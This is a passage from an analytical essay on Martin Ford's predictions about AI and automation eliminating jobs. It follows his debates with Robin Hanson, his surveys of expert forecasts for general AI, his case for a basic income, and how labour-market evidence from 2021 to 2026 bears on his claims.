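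Hanson found four reasons for that belief in the book. He thought Frey and Osborne's 47% rested on unexplained judgments, and that the disappointing trends in wages and employment had many causes besides automation. Ford's third reason was the falling price of computing. If many jobs need about the same amount of computing power, they could all be automated at once when that much power becomes cheap enough. Hanson replied that computer prices had been falling dramatically for 70 years while machines displaced jobs at a fairly steady rate. That suggests that jobs vary widely in the computing power they need, and that no large group needs just slightly more than is affordable now. His argument is good for the levels of computing power already reached, but weaker for higher levels.

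The last reason was the demonstrations, such as Watson, self-driving cars and software that writes baseball reports. Hanson thought these influenced Ford most. Hanson had left physics for AI research in the 1980s, during an earlier wave of the same excitement, and he complained that Ford rarely suspected promoters of exaggerating. Ford's discussion of a hamburger machine in the *Fresh Air* interview supports that complaint.

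Hanson also offered bets. He had staked $1,200 at 12 to 1 that labour's share of American income would not fall below 40% by 2025, and $1,000 at 20 to 1 that computer and electronics hardware would not exceed 5% of the economy by then. He was right on both: labour's share was about 54% in 2025, and hardware stayed well below 5%. But the bets were weak tests of Ford's argument, since he could be right about a great deal of hardship without labour's share falling below 40%.

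His own timetable held up poorly, however. AI researchers had told him informally that their fields had covered 5 to 10% of the distance to human ability in 20 years. At that rate, covering the whole distance would take 200 to 400 years. Within a decade of the review, AI systems could match or beat most people at many of the tasks those researchers had been working on.

The two men disagreed most deeply about the demand argument. Hanson thought producers could make what the rich want. Ford discussed the review on a podcast that May, according to IEET's *Are We Heading for a Jobless Future?* (2015), but he had already answered the same objection in detail in *Why I Think Robin Hanson is Wrong* (2009). There he asked Hanson to imagine the transition. A breakthrough pushes unemployment past 15%, and people cut their spending. At 20%, homeowners who expect to lose their jobs stop paying their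 mortgages and hoard the money, since the banks can't evict everyone. Ford asked how the financial system would survive long enough for new luxury industries to appear.

Hanson responded that a sudden change would be disruptive but would not necessarily reduce production. Ford posted a graph showing that American output had fallen in the recent recession. Both could be right, because Ford was describing the transition and Hanson its eventual result.

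The pandemic later partly tested Ford's scenario. Unemployment jumped within weeks, but Congress sent people money, raised unemployment benefits and let many borrowers pause their mortgage payments. Household incomes rose and no wave of defaults followed. This fits Ford's view that people without wages need another source of income. It also shows that a government can provide one quickly, which his scenario left out.

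Hanson ended by complaining that the robots were "a distraction", since if Ford disliked inequality, he could argue for redistribution directly, whatever the cause. Truthdig similarly called the weak version of Ford's thesis (more automation) obviously true and the strong version (a robot takeover) probably false. Ford came close to accepting this in his remark to Morgan about bad jobs. But the cause of inequality still matters for deciding what to do, because training and stronger unions would help much less if machines could do most of the work.

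### Asking researchers about general intelligence

Ford kept his argument about jobs apart from the fear that AI might endanger humanity. He told Worrall in 2015 that such a threat was "definitely science fiction", at least for the time being. When McDonough raised it a year later, Ford still saw no danger in the near or intermediate future, but said people shouldn't dismiss the idea as silly.

For *Architects of Intelligence* (2018), Ford interviewed 23 prominent people in AI. He asked each for the year by which there would be a 50% chance of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI able to do roughly any intellectual task a person can. Eighteen answered, and the average was 2099. Only Ray Kurzweil, who said 2029, and Rodney Brooks, who said 2200, let him use their names. Four of the 18 gave 2040 or earlier, and seven gave 2118 or later.

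Ford told The Verge that most other surveys had given dates between 2040 and 2050, so his group was unusually pessimistic. An average from 18 hand-picked people is weak evidence of what the field thinks. A 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers estimated a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047. Ford's forecasts about jobs did not depend on any of these dates, since he thought specialised programs would be enough.

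### How much of the debate was Ford's doing?

Ford was early to the debate. He wrote on his blog in 2014 that he had been "a relatively lonely voice" for most of the previous five years. The blog Fabius Maximus (2014) dated the public's first clear view of the new automation to 2010 and named Ford among those who provided it. He also influenced others who had an audience. The host of KCRW's *The Robots Are Coming* left *The Lights in the Tunnel* unread for over a year, but became "a bit obsessed" after reading it.

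Martin Ford reached a large audience after 2015. His TED talk, *How we'll earn money in a future without jobs* (2017), had about 1.8 million views by early 2018 and later passed 3.1 million, according to one page that carries it. Publishers translated *Rise of the Robots* into more than 20 languages. Ford's *Selected Press, Media Appearances & Book Reviews* lists interviews on CNN, CNBC and PBS, among others, and articles in dozens of publications. It's his own list, and it doesn't measure whether he persuaded anyone. Some of the attention also misrepresented his views. The cover of the Japanese edition of his first book carried the claim that technology would take 75% of jobs. Ford protested on his blog that this was a thought experiment about the far future and that he had never predicted it.

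But other people did at least as much to start the debate. Fabius Maximus credits Erik Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee of MIT with bringing the subject into the mainstream through *Race Against the Machine*. They quote Ford in the book, so some of his influence may have come through it. The Oxford estimate then gave journalists a number, which Ford himself cited in 2014 when he described how the worry had spread.

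The state of the economy also influenced the debate. Autor and Dorn, in *How Technology Wrecks the Middle Class*, observed that four years after the recession the United States still had two million fewer jobs than before it, which had led pundits to ask whether computers were to blame. The Los Angeles Times' *‘Rise of the Robots’ and the threat of a jobless future* noted that such fears return with every downturn. In December 2016 Furman, Obama's chief economist, showed an audience newspaper headlines about automation from 1935, 1960 and 1980 in *Is This Time Different?*. He added that unemployment had shown no long-run trend since records began.

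The weak recovery helps explain how the debate began, but it is a poorer explanation for 2015 to 2018, when interest continued even as unemployment fell from above 5% to below 4%. By then there were self-driving cars and a computer champion at Go, and Ford had a bestseller that explained what such technology might mean for ordinary jobs. The subject would almost certainly have become news without him. But general audiences heard a version in which automation led to lasting unemployment and a basic income was the remedy, and Ford probably did more than most to spread it.

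Ford also earned money from the subject. He told Morgan that speaking engagements took up 60 to 70% of his working time, and he was helping the French bank Société Générale develop a "Rise of the Robots" fund that would let investors buy into robotics and AI companies. Both gave him a reason to keep the topic prominent, and the fund also gave him a reason to see the technology as powerful. But they don't explain where his argument came from, since he had already made it in 2009, when hardly anyone was buying his book.

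## From labour shortages to generative AI, 2021 to 2026

In October 2021, a few weeks after his fourth book, *Rule of the Robots*, came out, the Observer published Ford's article *Robots: stealing our jobs or solving labour shortages?*, which he puts first in the list of articles on his website. That autumn, some British petrol stations ran dry because there were too few tanker drivers. Four years earlier, Ford had warned in the Observer's sister paper, the Guardian, that driverless trucks might wipe out truck driving. The question in the title was a fair one to put to him, since he had spent more than a decade predicting a shortage of jobs rather than workers. By March 2022, the United States had about 12 million job openings and only about 6 million unemployed people.

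A shortage of workers is compatible with Ford's argument, since a firm that can't hire has a good reason to buy machines. Ford also thought the pandemic would speed up automation. Garbarino (2022) gives the reasoning in *The artificial intelligence storm is upon us*, a review of the book for the US Bureau of Labor Statistics. Businesses lay people off in a downturn, automate some of the work, and then avoid hiring everyone back. The economists Nir Jaimovich and Henry Siu had found this pattern in earlier American recessions, when most losses of routine jobs occurred. But after the pandemic, employment returned to its earlier level in little more than two years, compared with more than six after the 2008 crisis. Pay also rose fastest for the lowest-paid workers, whom Ford had expected to face the most pressure.

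### Warehouses before driverless cars

In FUTURES Podcast's *Artificial Intelligence Will Transform Everything w/ Martin Ford*, an interview from around the same time, the host held Ford "largely responsible" for popularising the idea that AI will steal people's jobs. Ford said new jobs would certainly appear, but he doubted there would be enough of them, or that people in routine jobs would have the talent or personality for them. He said some good jobs would survive in a worse form, with a low-paid worker and a machine replacing an experienced employee.

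He expected creative work to stay hard to automate, including the work of scientists and of lawyers who devise new strategies. He expected the same of work that depends on close relationships with people, and of skilled trades such as plumbing, where every house is different and the worker needs dexterity. Garbarino found only five occupations that the book directly names as safe bets: nurses, elder-care assistants, plumbers, electricians and mechanics. By adding the trades, Ford took account of dexterity, which his older test of predictable work had left out.

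Ford now applied the idea of predictability to places as well as tasks. He expected AI to advance quickly where a company controls the surroundings, as in an Amazon warehouse, and slowly on public roads. He told FUTURES Podcast that a "self-driving Uber" able to take a passenger anywhere was probably still far off. In a March 2022 interview, Modern CTO's *Confronting the Jobless Future with Martin Ford*, he cited Jeff Bezos's prediction that robots would grasp objects as well as humans within ten years. Ford thought Amazon's warehouses would then need far fewer people. A year later he expected this "within five years or so".

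So far the opposite has happened. In March 2025, Uber began sending driverless Waymo cars to customers in part of Austin, Texas. Amazon still had more than 1.5 million employees at the end of that year, about as many as when Ford made these forecasts. He may still be proved right about Amazon, as the New York Times reported in October 2025 that the company's robotics team hoped to avoid hiring 600,000 people by 2033. Picking one of thousands of different products off a shelf turned out to be very hard to automate, even in a tidy building. A taxi company can make a city more predictable by mapping its streets and keeping staff on call to help a car that runs into difficulty.

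By this time Ford was more suspicious of promoters than he had seemed to Hanson in 2015. When Elon Musk promised a humanoid robot that would shop for groceries, with a prototype in about a year, Ford called the shopping "pure fantasy". Tesla showed a prototype the following year, but it did not shop for groceries.

### What ChatGPT changed

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and made generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images or computer code on request, widely known. Ford told HowStuffWorks in 2023 that automating a knowledge job takes only software, not a robot or expensive machinery. He had said much the same about radiologists in 2011, but now anyone with a web browser could try an example. He repeated his test of whether a job can be learned from a record of past work and applied it to skilled writing, if the writing was fairly predictable. "Content marketers are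 in trouble," he said. He also expected AI instructors to outpace human teachers in high schools and colleges one day, though not with small children.

Davenport, the other expert in the HowStuffWorks article, thought that AI would gradually take over marginal tasks and that only people who refused to work with it would lose their jobs. The second claim doesn't follow from the first. If ten marketers each save a fifth of their week, eight can do the same work, and the other two may lose their jobs even if they were willing to use the software. Whether they do depends on whether the firm wants more marketing once it costs less.

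Radiology best supports Davenport's side. Garbarino's review describes diagnostic software as already eliminating radiologists' jobs, yet American hospitals offered a record number of training places in the field in 2025. Amazon's cashierless shops, another of the review's examples of automation, have done badly as a business, and in January 2026 the company announced that it would close them.

The evidence on freelancers is closer to Ford's view. Xiang Hui, Oren Reshef and Luofeng Zhou studied the online marketplace Upwork and found that after ChatGPT appeared, freelancers in the occupations most exposed to it, such as writing and editing, got about 2% fewer jobs a month and earned about 5% less. Highly rated freelancers did no better than the rest, which counts against the advice, given by both Ford and Davenport, that the most original people are the safest. Ford still called "genuinely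 creative jobs" the best ones to have, but a client who needs only a competent illustration may not care how creative the illustrator is.

### The new edition and the end of capitalism

By 2025 Ford was again a regular guest on programmes about AI and work. Metacast's *How AI Will Impact the Future of Work* (2025) lists him in a discussion that October with the economist Betsey Stevenson and the journalist Kara Swisher. A new edition of *Rise of the Robots* came out on 2 June 2026. That day Ford appeared on the Breaking Math podcast, which titled one part of the conversation "The Awakening of Economists".

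Three weeks later the Polish business daily Puls Biznesu carried Ford's interview with the Danish paper Børsen. Its headline, in pb.pl's *Początek końca kapitalizmu* (2026), is a question about whether this is the beginning of the end of capitalism. Ford said that in the longer run a significant part of society would inevitably be unable to find traditional work. Many people might be left to fend for themselves, he said, which would work neither socially nor economically and could be the beginning of the end of capitalism. His reason was the demand argument he had made in 2009.

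The phrase is new, but Ford had expressed the idea behind it before. In 2022 he told Modern CTO that a market economy cannot run if nobody has money to buy anything, and that the alternative would be "some kind of communism". He compared employers to fishermen who know that the fish are running out. A captain who stays in port saves no fish, because the other boats take the catch, so only a government can solve the problem. On this view, a basic income would preserve capitalism, and the warning to Børsen describes what happens if governments do nothing.

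Ford's plan had become simpler since 2009. He told Modern CTO that the state should start with a very low basic income, perhaps only a token amount, and raise it as the problem grew. He preferred a general tax on business profits to a "robot tax" because nobody can say exactly what counts as a robot. He also rejected a government job guarantee because it would need a large bureaucracy to supervise work that might be pointless, and would leave out people too troubled to hold a job. He didn't expect Congress to act before a crisis, but the speed of the pandemic payments encouraged him.

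The interviewer, Joel Beasley, asked why companies would not spend their higher profits and so create jobs elsewhere. Ford answered that their suppliers would be automating too, and asked how the money would reach a former McDonald's worker. This is a good reply to the idea that suppliers will do the hiring, but it leaves out what the owners do with their gains. A shareholder might, for example, hire the worker as a gardener. Moody's Analytics estimated in 2025 that the top tenth of American earners accounted for about half of all consumer spending. An economy can evidently depend on spending by the rich for quite a while, though it would then suffer badly if they became worried and cut back.

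### Executives' forecasts and the return on investment

On 27 August 2026 the left-wing American magazine In These Times published Ford's fullest article of the year, *AI Is Coming for All of Our Jobs*. It cites almost nothing later than 2025, so Ford may well have written it for the new edition. It opens with a May 2025 warning from Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, that AI could destroy half of entry-level white-collar jobs within a few years. A month later Jim Farley, who runs the carmaker Ford, said that AI would replace "literally half" of all white-collar workers in the United States. The article cites a Wall Street Journal report that executives had been saying such things privately for months.

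These forecasts show what managers intend, which matters because managers decide whom to hire, but they are weaker evidence of what will work. Amodei sells the technology. The payments company Klarna boasted in 2024 that its AI assistant did the work of 700 customer service agents, but a year later it was recruiting people again because quality had suffered. Farley complained in November 2025 that his company could not fill 5,000 jobs for mechanics, which illustrates the other half of Martin Ford's argument.

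Ford then turns to Mechanize, a San Francisco start-up that wants to automate all human labour as fast as possible. Its backers include Patrick Collison, who runs the payments company Stripe, and Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist. Mechanize measures its potential market by workers' total pay, about $18 trillion a year in the United States and $60 trillion worldwide. But wages are a poor guide to what the sellers of AI could earn. If several companies offer software that can do a $60,000 job, competition might push the price down to $6,000, and the other $54,000 would go to employers and their customers. Ford also leaves out how long the founders thought this would take, though two of them discussed their views in April 2025 on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast, in an episode called "AGI is Still 30 Years Away".

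In the article's best argument, Ford reasons that the AI industry must eventually earn a return on its spending, most likely from the wages its customers could save. In These Times puts the 2025 investment of Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft at $410 billion, while OpenAI expected to lose about $5 billion in 2024. OpenAI's revenue more than tripled in 2025, to about $13 billion, but that was still small beside the investment. The pressure to earn a return is real and explains why companies will keep trying to automate jobs, but it doesn't ensure that they will succeed. Investors have lost fortunes before on railways and fibre-optic cable that the public later found very useful.

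### Learning on the job

Three weeks before that article, the German site FinanzNachrichten carried an interview in which Ford said AI won't take most jobs until models learn on the job. This is more cautious than the magazine headline.

A company trains a model at great expense, and the numbers that store what it has learned normally stay fixed while customers use it. The model can read documents and correct its mistakes within a task, but it loses those corrections afterwards unless somebody saves them as notes for it to read next time. A new accounts clerk, by contrast, learns in the first month that one supplier always bills twice and that the boss hates email. After a year the clerk knows hundreds of such things and is also better at the work. Notes can give the model these facts, if it finds the right note, but they do less to improve its skill. Retraining the model on the firm's records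 can improve its skill, but this costs money and can damage abilities it already had.

The condition makes Ford's test of whether a job can be learned from its record more precise, because a model that cannot keep learning makes poor use of records left out of its training. If models could keep learning, Ford's 2011 point about Watson would matter much more, because every copy could have what one copy learned on the job. Automation might then go from slow to very fast.

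Employers can still get round the condition by redesigning a job so that it needs less experience, as factories did when they broke a craft into simple steps. Ford expected this when he talked about good jobs turning into bad ones. Learning on the job would also not be enough for AI to replace a plumber, because plumbing is manual work.

The condition fits the long-run claim behind the headline about all of our jobs, that these technologies will "ultimately" displace human labour over years and decades. It fits Amodei's and Farley's forecasts much less well, because half of white-collar jobs could disappear within a few years only if models learned to learn very soon, or if half of those jobs needed little learning. Ford quotes both men without saying which he thinks likely.

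### What changed after 2013

In a 2013 article for computer scientists, Ford had said that routine work of every kind was at risk, and as late as 2022 his standard examples included fast-food restaurants, shops and warehouses. In The Future Of Work With Jacob Morgan's *Futurist Martin Ford on AI, Jobs, and the Future of Work*, a later conversation with Morgan, who had also interviewed him in 2018, he explained why white-collar jobs might vanish before blue-collar ones. He had thought since 2009 that junior office jobs were in danger, so his emphasis had changed more than his opinion.

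His evidence changed more. The early columns relied on the growth of computing power and on wage and productivity figures, while the 2026 article relies on executives' statements and technology companies' spending. The newer evidence is less directly connected to the labour market.

The biggest change is in timing. In 2022 Ford put AI with general human ability at least about fifty years away. By 2026 he was reporting that many top experts expected it within about five years. His forecasts about jobs had never depended on such AI, but a shorter wait for it strengthens his case. He kept his argument about demand, his doubts about retraining and his support for a basic income.

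### The employment figures

American unemployment was 4.0% in November 2026, but hiring had stalled and payrolls fell slightly, according to HRD America's *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs* (2026). Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI from May 2023 through October 2026, according to Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026). That is about 5,000 a month, compared with around 1.7 million layoffs and dismissals nationwide in an ordinary month. The count is rough. It may include cuts that companies would have made anyway, and it leaves out jobs lost when companies quietly stop hiring graduates.

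Peter McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics, reported in July 2026 that AI had still had no significant effect on the labour market. He and Maxim Massenkoff had explained their method in a study that March. They scored occupations by how far AI could do the tasks and how far people were already using it for those tasks at work. They then used the government's monthly household survey to compare unemployment among workers in the most exposed quarter with unemployment among those with no exposure. They found no systematic difference since late 2022. Among people aged 22 to 25, however, the rate of starting new jobs in exposed occupations had fallen by about 14%, a result that was only just statistically significant. Anthropic has an interest in the subject, but it does not take a single position on it, since its chief executive is the first person Ford's article cites in support of its argument.

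In August 2025, Erik Brynjolfsson and two Stanford colleagues reported a more worrying result, based on ADP payroll records covering millions of workers. They compared employment by age and occupation within the same firms, so that one company's bad year would not distort the result. Since late 2022, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% relative to the least exposed ones. Employment of older workers in the same occupations had not fallen and had often grown.

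Both results can be right. If people aged 22 to 25 make up 8% of an occupation, a 13% fall in their number removes only about 1% of its workers, which is easy to miss in a survey of households. The survey also assigns unemployed people to the occupation they last worked in, so a graduate who has never had a job doesn't count as an unemployed programmer. A graduate who goes back to university or works in a café doesn't count as unemployed at all. But rising interest rates and the end of the technology industry's hiring boom also hurt young programmers from 2022, and comparing workers within a firm removes only part of that effect.

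Brynjolfsson and his colleagues suggest that AI replaces the knowledge people get from books more easily than the knowledge they get from experience. Graduates start work with book knowledge and gain experience on the job. If they are right, this supports Ford's condition, because experienced workers would be protected by knowledge the models can't yet learn.
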